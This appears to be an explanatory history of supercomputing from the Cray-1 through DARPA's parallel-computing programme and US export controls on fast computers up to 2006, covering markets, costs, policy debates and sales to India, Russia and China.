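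The first official customer was NCAR. Its Cray-1 arrived on 11 July 1977 and cost $8.86 million, including nearly $1 million for disks, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. Bell gives a general price range of $5 million to $8 million. By late 1977 Cray Research had delivered machines to Los Alamos, NCAR and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body. The company had contracts for three more, two with the US Department of Defense and one with United Computing Systems, which sold computer time. Five of these six machines were for publicly funded bodies, and atmospheric scientists were as important to the company at this stage as weapons designers.

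The market soon grew beyond the weapons laboratories. *Cray-1 Machines* counts about 60 deliveries between 1976 and 1983, while Bell gives 80. If the two laboratories took about ten machines of each generation, as MacKenzie estimated, they bought between an eighth and a sixth of the Cray-1s and less than a tenth of the X-MPs that followed. Cray Research's brochure *Cray 1S* lists sixteen uses, starting with weather forecasting and petroleum research. Nuclear research and national defence are only two of the entries, and car and aircraft design are also included. A sales brochure shows which customers a company hoped to attract rather than which it had, but the oil industry was a proven market. Texas Instruments had already built six vector machines for seismic analysis, which uses sound waves to find oil.

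Industrial customers needed software, and governments had funded some of the most important programs. In 1971 NASA released NASTRAN, which calculates stresses in structures. Livermore wrote DYNA3D in the 1970s to simulate underground nuclear tests and whether bunkers would survive a missile strike. A commercial successor simulates car crashes. The equations for a bending steel frame are much the same in both cases, so carmakers benefited from weapons research, although the laboratories had not planned this.

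Public buyers also influenced the software market through their purchasing terms. The supercomputer centres that the National Science Foundation funded in the 1980s required their Crays to run Unix, an operating system already common on smaller computers. Software companies could then adapt one program for many makes of machine. According to the National Research Council, this and better compilers brought many private firms into supercomputing.

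### The later Crays and the failure of two rivals

Another designer, Steve Chen, led Cray Research's next success, the X-MP. First shipped in 1983, it had two and later four processors sharing one memory. Each processor had three paths to memory instead of one, so the Linpack loop could read two numbers and write one in the same cycle. With four processors, its peak was about 800 megaflop/s. The Y-MP of 1988 had up to eight processors and was generally the fastest supercomputer of its time, although individual Japanese processors could be faster.

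Seymour Cray meanwhile designed the Cray-2, which appeared in 1985 and was not compatible with the X-MP. He cooled it by immersing the circuits in liquid and used cheaper, slower memory chips so that he could fit many more of them. The first Cray-2 had more memory than all previously shipped Crays combined. But it had no chaining and only one path to memory per processor, and Asanovic judges that it generally beat the X-MP only on problems that needed its large memory.

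Control Data made another attempt in 1983, when it set up a subsidiary called ETA Systems to build a machine with a peak of 10 gigaflop/s. ETA cooled its processors with liquid nitrogen, which doubled their clock speed. However, it kept the STAR's basic design, in which vectors streamed from memory and arithmetic on single numbers was comparatively slow. Bell reports that the first customer rejected the machine because its harmonic mean speed on the Livermore Loops was too low. The harmonic mean is an average that heavily penalises slow results. A computer that runs one loop at 100 megaflop/s and another at 1 has an ordinary average of 50.5 but a harmonic mean of about 2, which is its actual speed if it does the same amount of work in each. The test measured the same weakness that had made the STAR frustrating at Livermore. Control Data, by then in financial difficulty, closed ETA in 1989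 and stopped designing supercomputers.

That year Cray Research faced the choice that Control Data had faced in 1972. It could not afford both Seymour Cray's next machine and a successor to the Y-MP, so it spun off Cray's project as Cray Computer Corporation, in Colorado. Cray wanted to build the Cray-3 from gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that can switch faster than silicon, but the company never found a reliable and affordable way to manufacture it. It delivered one prototype to NCAR for evaluation in 1993 and found no paying customers. Cray Computer filed for bankruptcy in 1995, with the faster Cray-4 close to completion. Cray started another company to build supercomputers from ordinary Intel processors, but died after a car accident in 1996.

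### Why cheap microprocessors won

According to the National Research Council's figures, a unit of sustained computing power cost about the same on the Cray-1 as on the Apple II, a home computer that was the best value of the late 1970s. By the early 2000s, however, computing on clusters of mass-produced processors cost roughly a tenth as much as on custom machines for programs that needed little communication between processors.

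Cray Research cut its price per megaflop/s, but not fast enough to keep up with microprocessors. NCAR paid $7.9 million for a Cray-1 without disks, or about $49,000 per megaflop/s of peak speed. The largest model of the T90, which Cray Research introduced in 1995, cost $39 million and could reach about 60 gigaflop/s, or $650 per megaflop/s. Ignoring inflation, the price per megaflop/s fell by about 21% a year. The speed of ordinary microprocessors grew by 59% a year from 1988, which at a constant price would reduce the cost of each operation by 37% a year. Bell says that Cray Research delivered only one T90 of the largest size.

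Sales volume explains most of the difference. Asanovic counts a vector supercomputer as a success if it sells more than a hundred. If a processor cost, say, $50 million to design, the design would add $500,000 to the price of each of a hundred supercomputers but only $5 to each of ten million chips. Volume also paid for better factories. Crays had long used fast transistor circuits that used a lot of power, but the desktop computer industry invested so much in cheaper, cooler CMOS chips that they became competitive in speed. Vector makers then switched to CMOS, but they could not afford to optimise every circuit by hand as Intel did, so their processors ran at lower clock speeds. In 2002 a desktop computer for under $1,000 had a faster clock than any vector supercomputer, and its peak speed was within a factor of four of the best vector processors.

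Smaller machines took customers well before that. In the 1980s companies such as Convex sold "mini-supercomputers" for $0.5 million to $1 million, about a tenth of the price of a Cray, and attracted buyers by matching Cray's software. Ardent, where Bell had worked, sold about two thousand still cheaper machines, each roughly as fast as a Cray-1. Bell estimates that together they did more arithmetic per month than all of Cray Research's computers. In 1989 Eugene Brooks, a Livermore scientist, gave a talk called "Attack of the Killer Micros", and the phrase came into wide use. Bell estimates that it took eight to ten microprocessors to match one vector processor, but buyers could afford many more than ten.

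The extra money spent on a vector machine bought faster access to memory. In 2002 the fastest vector processors could read about 50 gigabytes per second from main memory, while the fastest microprocessors managed about one. That speed could justify the price for programs that accessed memory irregularly, which some government users still needed. But the type of memory traditional in vector machines cost about ten times as much per bit as ordinary memory, and most commercial users could manage without it. The federal government accounted for 70% to 80% of American high-end sales in 2003, which suggests that the makers had become dependent on public orders again after a period of wider demand.

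Even the laboratories changed how they bought computers. According to *50 Years of Computation*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Livermore depended on a single supplier for the speed it needed, up to and including the Crays. It later began to consider price as well as speed. Cray Research tried to adapt by building a parallel machine from another company's microprocessors in 1993 and a low-cost vector machine that started at $250,000, but Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, bought it in 1996. Tera Computer, a small Seattle company, acquired the Cray business in 2000 and renamed itself Cray Inc. According to HPE's *A supercomputing journey inspired by curiosity*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought Cray Inc. in 2019.

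## The Pentagon's bet on parallel machines, 1983–1994

Cheap microprocessors could replace a Cray only if hundreds of them worked together on one problem, and in the early 1980s few people knew how to make them do that. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that pays outside researchers to try risky ideas, funded much of the research. The weapons laboratories had supported new designs by ordering machines they meant to use. DARPA had no laboratories and no weapons simulations to run, so it could pay for many designs at once and drop the disappointing ones.

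### A programme for thinking machines

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was a plan for artificial intelligence. Its founding document, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. It described a radar that lost track of four approaching aircraft when they suddenly split up. Programmers back home needed several days to correct the fault, and DARPA officials wanted computers that could adapt on the spot.

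DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on the Strategic Computing program in its first five years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the total at more than $1 billion by 1993. New kinds of computer received about $85 million for the fiscal years 1985 to 1987. Much of the rest went to chips, vision and speech software, research equipment and the military applications.

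Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computer design and artificial intelligence were all ready for large advances. He also wanted to revive university research after the budget cuts of the 1970s. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, won support for the plan from a Congress alarmed by Japan's new computing programmes, while President Reagan was raising defence spending.

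Kahn estimated that intelligent software would need a thousand times more computing power to respond in real time, and he doubted that faster single processors could supply it. Light travels 3.75 metres in one cycle of the Cray-1's clock but less than 4 millimetres in a cycle a thousand times shorter, and signals in wires are slower still. Designers could shorten the wires by packing circuits more tightly, but that concentrated the heat.

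This limit was further off than many people at DARPA believed. Vector machines kept improving throughout the 1980s, and microprocessor clocks sped up for another two decades. But even at the 59% a year that microprocessors achieved from 1988, a single processor would improve by a factor of only about 100 in ten years, so Kahn's factor of 1,000 required many processors.

### The lesson of ILLIAC IV

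DARPA had paid for a parallel machine before, the ILLIAC IV. Daniel Slotnick, whose SOLOMON design Livermore had wanted, took his ideas to the University of Illinois, where work on the machine began in 1966. It was supposed to have 256 processors and reach a gigaflop/s. The manufacturer, Burroughs, built only 64 of the processors, which ran at about 50 megaflop/s. The price rose from $8 million to $31 million, and software costs then roughly doubled the total.

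Kahn considered ILLIAC IV a useful experiment because for some problems it was the fastest computer in the world after 1975. Stephen Squires, who came from the NSA to run DARPA's parallel computer projects, thought it showed what to avoid. Nearly every component was new, so trouble with any of them could delay the whole machine. Squires preferred to change one technology at a time. He gave small sums to ideas and simulations and larger sums to prototypes that worked, and he usually ended projects that had made little progress after two years. By mid-1986 he had 23 projects. Universities generally had to work with a company that could manufacture the result.

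The NSA meanwhile tried the older approach. It asked contractors for a computer a thousand times as fast as a Cray, took a year to write the requirements and cancelled the project in 1988 before anyone built the machine. DARPA's method did not prevent every such mistake. Its Monarch project, at the engineering firm BBN, combined custom processors, switches and circuit boards, and BBN abandoned it in 1989 after large cost overruns.

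### How processors share a problem

In some parallel machines, all the processors share one memory. This is convenient for programmers, but the processors compete for access as their number grows. Most of the largest machines instead give each processor its own memory, which the others cannot read, so programs must explicitly send data between processors. This method is called message passing. Makers at first had their own message-passing commands, so a program written for one machine needed changes to run on another. Neely credits two shared sets of commands, PVM and then, in 1994, the Message Passing Interface (MPI), with solving this problem. MPI became the standard in scientific computing.

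Suppose a simulation covers a cube of 64 million cells, 400 along each edge. With 64 processors, each one handles a block of a million cells and has to exchange values along six faces of 10,000 cells each, or 6% of the block. With 64,000 processors, each block has only 1,000 cells, and the six faces total 600 cells, or 60% of the block. Splitting the same problem among more processors therefore leaves each one with less arithmetic for every number it sends.

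Each message, however short, also takes some time to start. If a cell takes 10 microseconds to calculate, a block of 1,000 cells takes 10 milliseconds. Six messages with a start-up time of 100 microseconds each add 0.6 milliseconds, so the processor waits for about 6% of the time. If the processor becomes ten times as fast but the network stays the same, the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond and the waiting still takes 0.6, so the program runs only 6.6 times as fast. Uneven work causes further delay because processors that finish a time step early must wait for the slowest one.

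Large blocks reduce these losses, which helps explain the thousandfold speedups that Sandia reported in 1988 on problems enlarged to suit its 1,024 processors. According to the National Research Council, Amdahl's law was usually taken in the early 1980s to mean that parallel machines would speed up many programs only by factors of tens or low hundreds. Sandia's result gave buyers who wanted finer simulations a reason to consider machines with a thousand processors.

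DARPA deserves only part of the credit. nCUBE, a start-up with no DARPA development contract, built Sandia's machine. The machine's network followed a layout devised at the California Institute of Technology, where DARPA had paid for some of the research.

### From the CM-1 to the CM-5

The Connection Machine was the programme's best-known product. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 1981 for artificial intelligence. In an ordinary computer, data must wait to pass between a large memory and a single processor. Hillis wanted to divide the memory into tens of thousands of small pieces and give each piece its own simple processor.

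Hillis helped found Thinking Machines in 1983. Early the next year DARPA agreed to pay $3 million for a prototype with about 16,000 processors, with an option to quadruple its size for another $1.65 million. The company used the contract to attract $16 million from private investors. It finished the prototype in May 1985, six weeks early, and was selling the full 65,536-processor CM-1 by the following spring.

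These processors were very weak. Each worked on one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps and multiplying them took roughly a thousand. They had no floating-point hardware, partly because DARPA did not want Cray and other manufacturers to think it was sponsoring a competitor. The network was slow too. Every processor received the same instruction at once, which suited work such as adjusting all the points in an image. But when a program branched, the processors on one branch sat idle while the others worked.

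Scientists wanted to use the machine for problems such as fluid flow, and the CM-2 of 1987 offered floating-point chips. In March 1991 Thinking Machines claimed a speed record of 5.2 gigaflop/s for it. Two months later Intel's Delta, another DARPA project, reached 8.6 gigaflop/s with 128 processors, compared with 65,536 in a full CM-2. The Delta combined Intel's commercial i860 chip with a fast network based on work at the California Institute of Technology.

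Thinking Machines abandoned most of Hillis's original design in the CM-5, which it delivered in 1992. Each processor was now a SPARC workstation chip with added vector hardware, and could follow its own instructions. The network was much more powerful and could grow with the machine. The National Research Council uses this change to illustrate two lessons of the period, the importance of strong processors and of fast networks. Squires had also calculated that, for a machine capable of a trillion operations per second, a thousand processors running at a billion each would be less risky than a million running at a million each. With the thousand faster processors, a programmer has to find only a thousand tasks that can run at the same time, and any sequential step runs on a fast processor.

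Thinking Machines failed despite the better design. Its revenue peaked at $92 million in 1992, but its annual profit never exceeded $1 million. It lost $20 million in 1993 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Roland and Shiman give its total sales as 125 machines in one place and 150 in another, and estimate that commercial customers bought only about a tenth of them. DARPA bought at least 24. Its orders supported the machine's development but did not lead to a private market. Explanations for the failure include extravagant spending, the end of the Cold War and competition from Intel and Cray. The machines were also hard to program, and many seem to have stood idle for lack of software.

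### The NSF centres and the 1991 Act

The National Science Foundation (NSF) aimed more simply to let more researchers use supercomputers already on the market. In 1983 only three American universities had a supercomputer, and some scientists travelled to Europe for computer time. In 1984 the NSF bought time at three existing centres and began choosing sites for five new ones. Researchers elsewhere could use the new centres through the NSF's network, NSFNET.

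The centre in Pittsburgh supported 1,700 researchers between 1986 and 1989. They modelled bacterial growth, improved the design of aluminium cans and analysed two million votes cast in Congress over 200 years. The centre also ran two-week summer courses for newcomers. When it installed a new Cray in 1989, proposals surged, which suggests that a shortage of machines had held back research. The centres took less technical risk than DARPA and trained many more users.

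Other agencies had their own programmes, with little coordination. By one count, there were 38 parallel computer projects under seven organisations in 1985. A White House committee proposed a joint effort in 1987, and Senator Al Gore promoted the idea in Congress. Several of President George H. W. Bush's advisers objected that the government should not favour particular industries. Michael Boskin, the president's chief economist, reportedly asked what the difference was between potato chips and semiconductor chips.

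Bush nevertheless signed the High Performance Computing Act in December 1991. It backed a joint programme to develop much faster computers and software for them, build a national research network and train more specialists. Officials justified the expense with "grand challenges", scientific problems such as predicting climate change. The programme aimed to increase useful computing power a thousandfold by 1996, to trillions of operations per second.

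The Act provided no funding, according to Roland and Shiman, so agencies had to obtain the money through their annual budgets. The planned total for 1993 was $796 million, including $275 million for DARPA and $225 million for the NSF, according to *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. Much of this money paid for work already under way. The White House's request for 1992, for example, was $638 million, only $149 million more than the year before.

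The HPCC Program (1994), as the joint effort was called, listed among its successes more than a dozen research centres with over 100 large parallel machines. This shows that the money put computers into use, but gives little evidence of what scientists did with them. GAO noted in 1994 that the Clinton administration, with Gore as vice-president, had widened the programme to support the "information superhighway".

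### Whether the bet paid off

Strategic Computing failed by its original standard. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though the navy used some of the battle software. By the early 1990s the agency had replaced machine intelligence with speed as its main computing goal.

Critics also complained that DARPA had chosen winners among the makers of parallel computers. By 1993 it had helped place 44 Intel and 24 Thinking Machines computers at research sites, but no new machines from nCUBE, Kendall Square Research or MasPar, the main rivals without DARPA development contracts. Researchers told GAO that two or three copies of a prototype were enough for testing, and some thought the additional orders distorted the market. A laboratory that could get an Intel machine quickly through DARPA had less reason to try a competitor's.

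The same investigation found that software had fallen far behind. DARPA's 1993 budget allotted $119.5 million to computing systems and $49.7 million to software and algorithms, though the first figure may include some basic software. Agency officials replied that they already funded most of the leading software researchers. Users also lacked reliable test results. One NASA official had heard the CM-5's performance called everything from "terrific" to "atrocious" but had seen no figures. Bell (1992) had similarly argued in *Ultracomputers* that DARPA's pursuit of a teraflop/s had pushed aside benchmarks and practical usefulness. His objection is harder to dismiss as a competitor's grievance because he had led one of the panels that planned the federal programme. Squires lost his post in August 1993.

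Critics also point to the number of companies that disappeared. The National Research Council lists more than forty failed ventures, many of them inspired by Strategic Computing. But the list includes ETA and Cray Computer, which built vector machines, and Suprenum, a German project. Kendall Square failed without a DARPA development contract. The number of closures suggests that public money and enthusiasm drew more firms into the market than its few customers could support, but it is weak evidence that DARPA destroyed businesses that would otherwise have survived.

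The council defends the programme on the grounds that it shifted competition from vector machines, in which Japanese companies had caught up, to computers built from commercial processors. American firms had more experience with these, and falling chip prices would work in their favour. From the late 1980s DARPA put more of its money into such computers, including the CM-5, Intel's Paragon and Cray's T3D. IBM, Sun, Silicon Graphics and others entered the market in the 1990s and typically hired engineers from the failed pioneers. By 2003 American companies had 88% of the market for the most powerful systems.

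DARPA cannot be responsible for all of that share. Trade barriers kept Japanese supercomputers out of the United States for part of the period, and sales of personal computers and workstations would have made microprocessors cheap anyway. The council leaves open whether the change of direction was deliberate, and the CM-1's custom processors suggest that DARPA did not begin with this strategy. It is easier to credit DARPA's projects with giving American engineers early experience of connecting large numbers of processors, which the microprocessor industry had little reason to pay for.

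## Export controls on fast computers, from the Cold War to 2006

While DARPA paid companies to build faster computers, other American officials decided who abroad could buy them. A computer that forecasts the weather can also help to design a nuclear weapon. The United States therefore required exporters to get a licence for machines above a certain speed, with stricter limits for countries it trusted less. These controls were practical when a few companies made all the fast computers, but became much harder to enforce once buyers could assemble their own from the commercial microprocessors that DARPA had come to favour.

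### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's sale.

It is hard to tell how much export controls held back Soviet computing. In 1978 the head of the Pentagon's export controls estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's record, cites this estimate but puts more weight on the Soviet economy's inability to absorb the technology it did obtain. Soviet policy also contributed to the lag. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin, Sofronov and colleagues, 1994)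 reports that the Soviet Union forbade its computer designers to use Western parts. In the early 1990s Russian factories still could not make a microprocessor as complex as Intel's 386, which was already common in personal computers.

CoCom did not cover sales to countries outside the communist world. After Japanese companies began making supercomputers in the early 1980s, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate such sales. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes the agreement as a set of informal guidelines, which American manufacturers accused Japan of enforcing too loosely. The system worked reasonably well for a few years because early supercomputers were large, few and dependent on the maker's engineers, so a buyer could hardly acquire or run one in secret.

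Manufacturers wanted to know exactly which machines the rules covered. In 1988 Congress defined a supercomputer for licensing purposes as a machine capable of at least 160 megaflop/s, the peak speed of the twelve-year-old Cray-1. Two years later the Commerce Department replaced this figure with limits of 100, 150 and 300 megaflop/s for different groups of countries.

A licence could also include safeguards at the buyer's site to detect weapons work on the machine. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a plan to give the manufacturer's staff access to a Cray intended for a network of Israeli universities. The Wisconsin Project, a research group opposed to such sales, doubted that this was enough because some of the universities had links to nuclear research.

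### India's request for a Cray

India was a difficult case because it was neither an American ally nor a member of the Soviet bloc. It wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* explains that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful machines took over 150 hours, more than six of the ten days being forecast. But India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, and American officials feared military use and leaks to Moscow.

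India and the United States spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. India said that American operators and surprise inspections would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands. India had also shown interest in a Japanese machine, which probably strengthened its position.

The Indian government asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that in October 1987 it settled for the one-processor X-MP/14, for $20 million. Until then Cray had sold this model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. In *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a record of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, the minister said that the smaller machine met the country's needs and used the same processors as the larger one. The restriction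 therefore halved the computer's speed but did not keep any technology from India.

India's weather centre, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* (1996) that it stayed under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. In 1992 an Indian newspaper complained that engineers working on a combat aircraft and missiles had tried to use the machine for urgent calculations and been turned away. Cray Research cited the complaint as evidence that the safeguards worked.

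A second sale failed. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a Washington Post article, describes a $10 million X-MP that Cray built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies argued for two years about how to keep the institute from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles, until India withdrew in December 1992. By then the design was eleven years old and nobody else wanted the machine, so Cray used it to test spare parts.

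India had meanwhile built its own computers. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which introduced the PARAM 8000 in 1991 with a rating of 1 gigaflop/s, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*. PARAM used up to 256 transputers, British microprocessors with built-in links for connecting to one another. It cost about $350,000, and by 1993 the latest model was 28 times as powerful, presumably in peak speed, as the Cray that India had agreed to buy.

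Cray's representative in Washington said the American government had essentially created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to develop its own machine. He compared selling India a Cray to selling an assault rifle to someone who could already make a pistol. Other supporters of controls argued that the years of waiting had delayed India's weapons work.

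The earlier struggle over the weather computer more likely led India to build PARAM than the loss of the Bangalore Cray did, though the loss is the popular explanation. C-DAC was three years old when it introduced PARAM, a year before the Cray deal collapsed. PARAM may have made it easier for India to abandon the Bangalore purchase.

PARAM was also a poorer substitute than its peak speed suggested. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 machines, four of them abroad. An engineer who had helped adapt the weather centre's program for PARAM, and who later joined Cray's parent company, said it gave inexact results and did not speed up properly. C-DAC's director replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met its targets. Both men had commercial interests, but the customers' choices favour the engineer's account. India's main nuclear research centre planned to buy a Cray because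 its own parallel computers needed modified programs, and the weather centre bought another Cray in 2001. IBM had already installed a 1.4-gigaflop/s machine at the institute in Bangalore in 1994, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*.

### How the regulations measured speed

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation starts with *R*, the number of operations, in millions, that one arithmetic unit can finish per second at its peak. The regulation then adjusts for word length, the number of bits *W* in each number, by multiplying *R* by

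*L* = 1/3 + *W*/96

*L* is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. A chip that can add and multiply in the same cycle counts as two units.

The second adjustment is for computers with several processors. The fastest one counts in full, and each of the others counts for 75% if they share a memory. For *n* identical processors with one arithmetic unit each,

rating = *R* × *L* × (1 + 0.75 × (*n* − 1))

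A machine with four processors, each able to finish 500 million 64-bit operations per second, would be rated at 500 × 1 × 3.25, or 1,625 MTOPS. If the processors handled only 32-bit numbers, the rating would be about 1,083. Adding two more 64-bit processors to the original machine would raise its rating to 2,375. Processors with separate memories counted for less when the links between them were slow or the machine had very many processors.

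The formula left out memory speed, which often determines how fast a scientific program runs. Experts who met at the Pentagon's request in 1997 found that delivered performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They still considered MTOPS usable for a single processor.

### Country tiers and rising limits

By 1993 workstation makers were complaining that they were losing sales to Asian competitors because of the 195 MTOPS limit. The Clinton administration announced a new limit of 2,000 but adopted one of 1,500 in 1994. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) attributes the lower figure to Japanese objections, while Johnston attributes it to lobbying by the American arms control agency.

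CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and has a common list of sensitive goods, but members decide on their own exports and cannot veto each other's. American companies could therefore argue more forcefully that strict national rules would only send customers elsewhere.

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, chiefly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 included most of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia. Tier 3 covered about 50 countries where officials saw a risk of weapons development or diversion, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing.

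The table gives the speeds, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence. The figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Merged with Tier 1 | 85,000 |
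| March 2002 | Merged with Tier 1 | 190,000 |

The first three Tier 3 figures applied to civilian buyers. Military buyers had lower limits, starting at 2,000 in 1996, until the bureau abolished the distinction in October 2000. The distinction was based on eight-processor machines being harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones, which was no longer true. The limit of 190,000 lasted until 2006. From December 2003, machines below it needed no licence for any country not under embargo or sanctions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003).

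The Tier 3 limit rose 27-fold in about six years. Microprocessors improving by 59% a year would account for a factor of about 17, and ordinary servers also came to contain more processors. Officials set the limit of 28,000 because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months. The limit of 190,000 matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. In practice, the government set the limit just above the performance of machines that manufacturers were about to sell in large numbers.

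### The machines in Russia and China

Under the 1996 rules, exporters were largely responsible for judging whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several American computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence. They were rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military buyers, and GAO calculated that joining them might produce 9,000 or even 14,000 MTOPS.

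Silicon Graphics said that it had not recognised the laboratory's other name and that the Russians had told it the machines were for environmental science. This was a weak excuse, because the Commerce Department had listed the institute as a weapons design centre in a 1995 handbook for exporters, and the institute's own website mentioned nuclear explosives. The American government had also recently refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell similar computers to the same ministry. Milhollin pointed out that Washington would probably not have known about the sale if Mikhailov had not boasted of it.

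Russia also obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. (Ivan Sofronov, who co-wrote the 1994 paper on controlling computers, headed computational mathematics there.) The United States demanded the computers back. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

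In China the problem was less often an illegal sale than a lack of information. William Reinsch, the head of the Bureau of Export Administration, told Congress in April 1997 that China had 47 American supercomputers. Reports in June put the number of machines above 2,000 MTOPS in the hundreds, because Chinese buyers had added processor boards to machines rated at about 1,900, which was easy to do, as the worked example above shows. One Sun computer turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, and China returned it that November. The Chinese government said that it used the computers for work such as weather forecasting and earthquake research. American officials could not easily check this, and a Senate subcommittee complained in January 1998 that the officials had not inspected any of the supercomputers exported to China, before or after the sale.

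Congress responded in the defence authorization act that President Clinton signed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and the arms control agency then had ten days to object, and any objection meant the exporter needed a licence. The president had to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the notification level. The Commerce Department also had to check on machines after delivery, which proved hard to do. In January 2002 a Commerce official reported a backlog of about 700 checks, although it included computers too slow to need controls any longer.

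In May 1999, a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox published its findings on technology transfers to China. It found that Chinese users had circumvented American policy and were combining slower computers to get more speed. It also found that the line between private and state companies was too blurred to separate civilian from military buyers. The committee called for annual intelligence assessments, tests of how well exported machines would work in clusters, and lower export limits if China refused inspections. The administration agreed that it needed better access, but replied that no country would accept unannounced visits and that inspecting every site would be wasteful.

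### What could be controlled

The administration had based the 1996 reforms partly on a study it had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, set out a way of testing whether controls rested on sound premises. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) applied it again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which lists three premises that must all hold:

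1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them nobody can solve these problems or can do so only much less well.
2. Some countries of concern to the United States have the scientific and military ability to pursue such work.
3. High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

Raising the limit makes it easier to enforce, because fewer companies make machines above it, but it also means more military work can be done on machines below it. The 1995 study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and projected that this level would reach 7,000 by 1997. The government chose the same figure, 7,000 MTOPS, as the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3.

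The third premise depended on how a machine was built. Goodman, Levin, Sofronov and colleagues had explained that manufacturers made microprocessors by the hundred thousand, that a suitcase could hold hundreds of them, and that owners replaced broken ones without calling the maker. Controlling such chips was hopeless. Custom parts were easier to restrict, but a parallel machine might have only a few of them. In Intel's iPSC/860, the hardest parts to obtain were the chips that passed messages between processors. Goodman and his colleagues thought software was a greater obstacle, since Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the system programs, and its hardware was almost useless without them. Transputers removed much of this obstacle because they came with standard software that worked on one chip or many.

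By 1998 the first premise had also weakened. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found many military applications, but few that strongly satisfied all three conditions. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter, for example, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, well below any limit in the table. The study called controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past."

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) was harsher, calling the system ineffective because it restricted individual machines while buyers could connect as many permitted ones as they liked. Researchers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit. Livermore estimated that connecting computers added only 10% to 30% to their price and that the resulting clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel machines.

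The auditors objected to both the higher limits and the president's reasons for them. The law required a report on what foreign suppliers could offer, every militarily significant use of computers up to the new level, and the effect of those uses on American security. The August 2000 report discussed clusters without mentioning that they already exceeded the limit. It covered 22 military applications, although the 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. It also claimed that most countries could not make good military use of such machines. The Pentagon officials responsible for this claim relied on the Stanford study, which had said that it could not settle the question because the government had provided too little information.

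The last objection seems the most damaging. If a government can't stop the spread of computers of a certain speed, it has good reason to stop restricting them, whatever their military uses. But it still needs to know what its rivals will do with them, and GAO found no evidence that anyone had worked this out. The Commerce and Defense departments rejected GAO's proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying such matters, but provided no documents when GAO asked for them.

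### The defenders' reply

Export controls could be worthwhile even if they only delayed a determined buyer or raised its costs, and supporters had some evidence that they did both. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that a cluster was much harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between disks and archives by hand. This argument is weaker for India and China, where, as Livermore pointed out, skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

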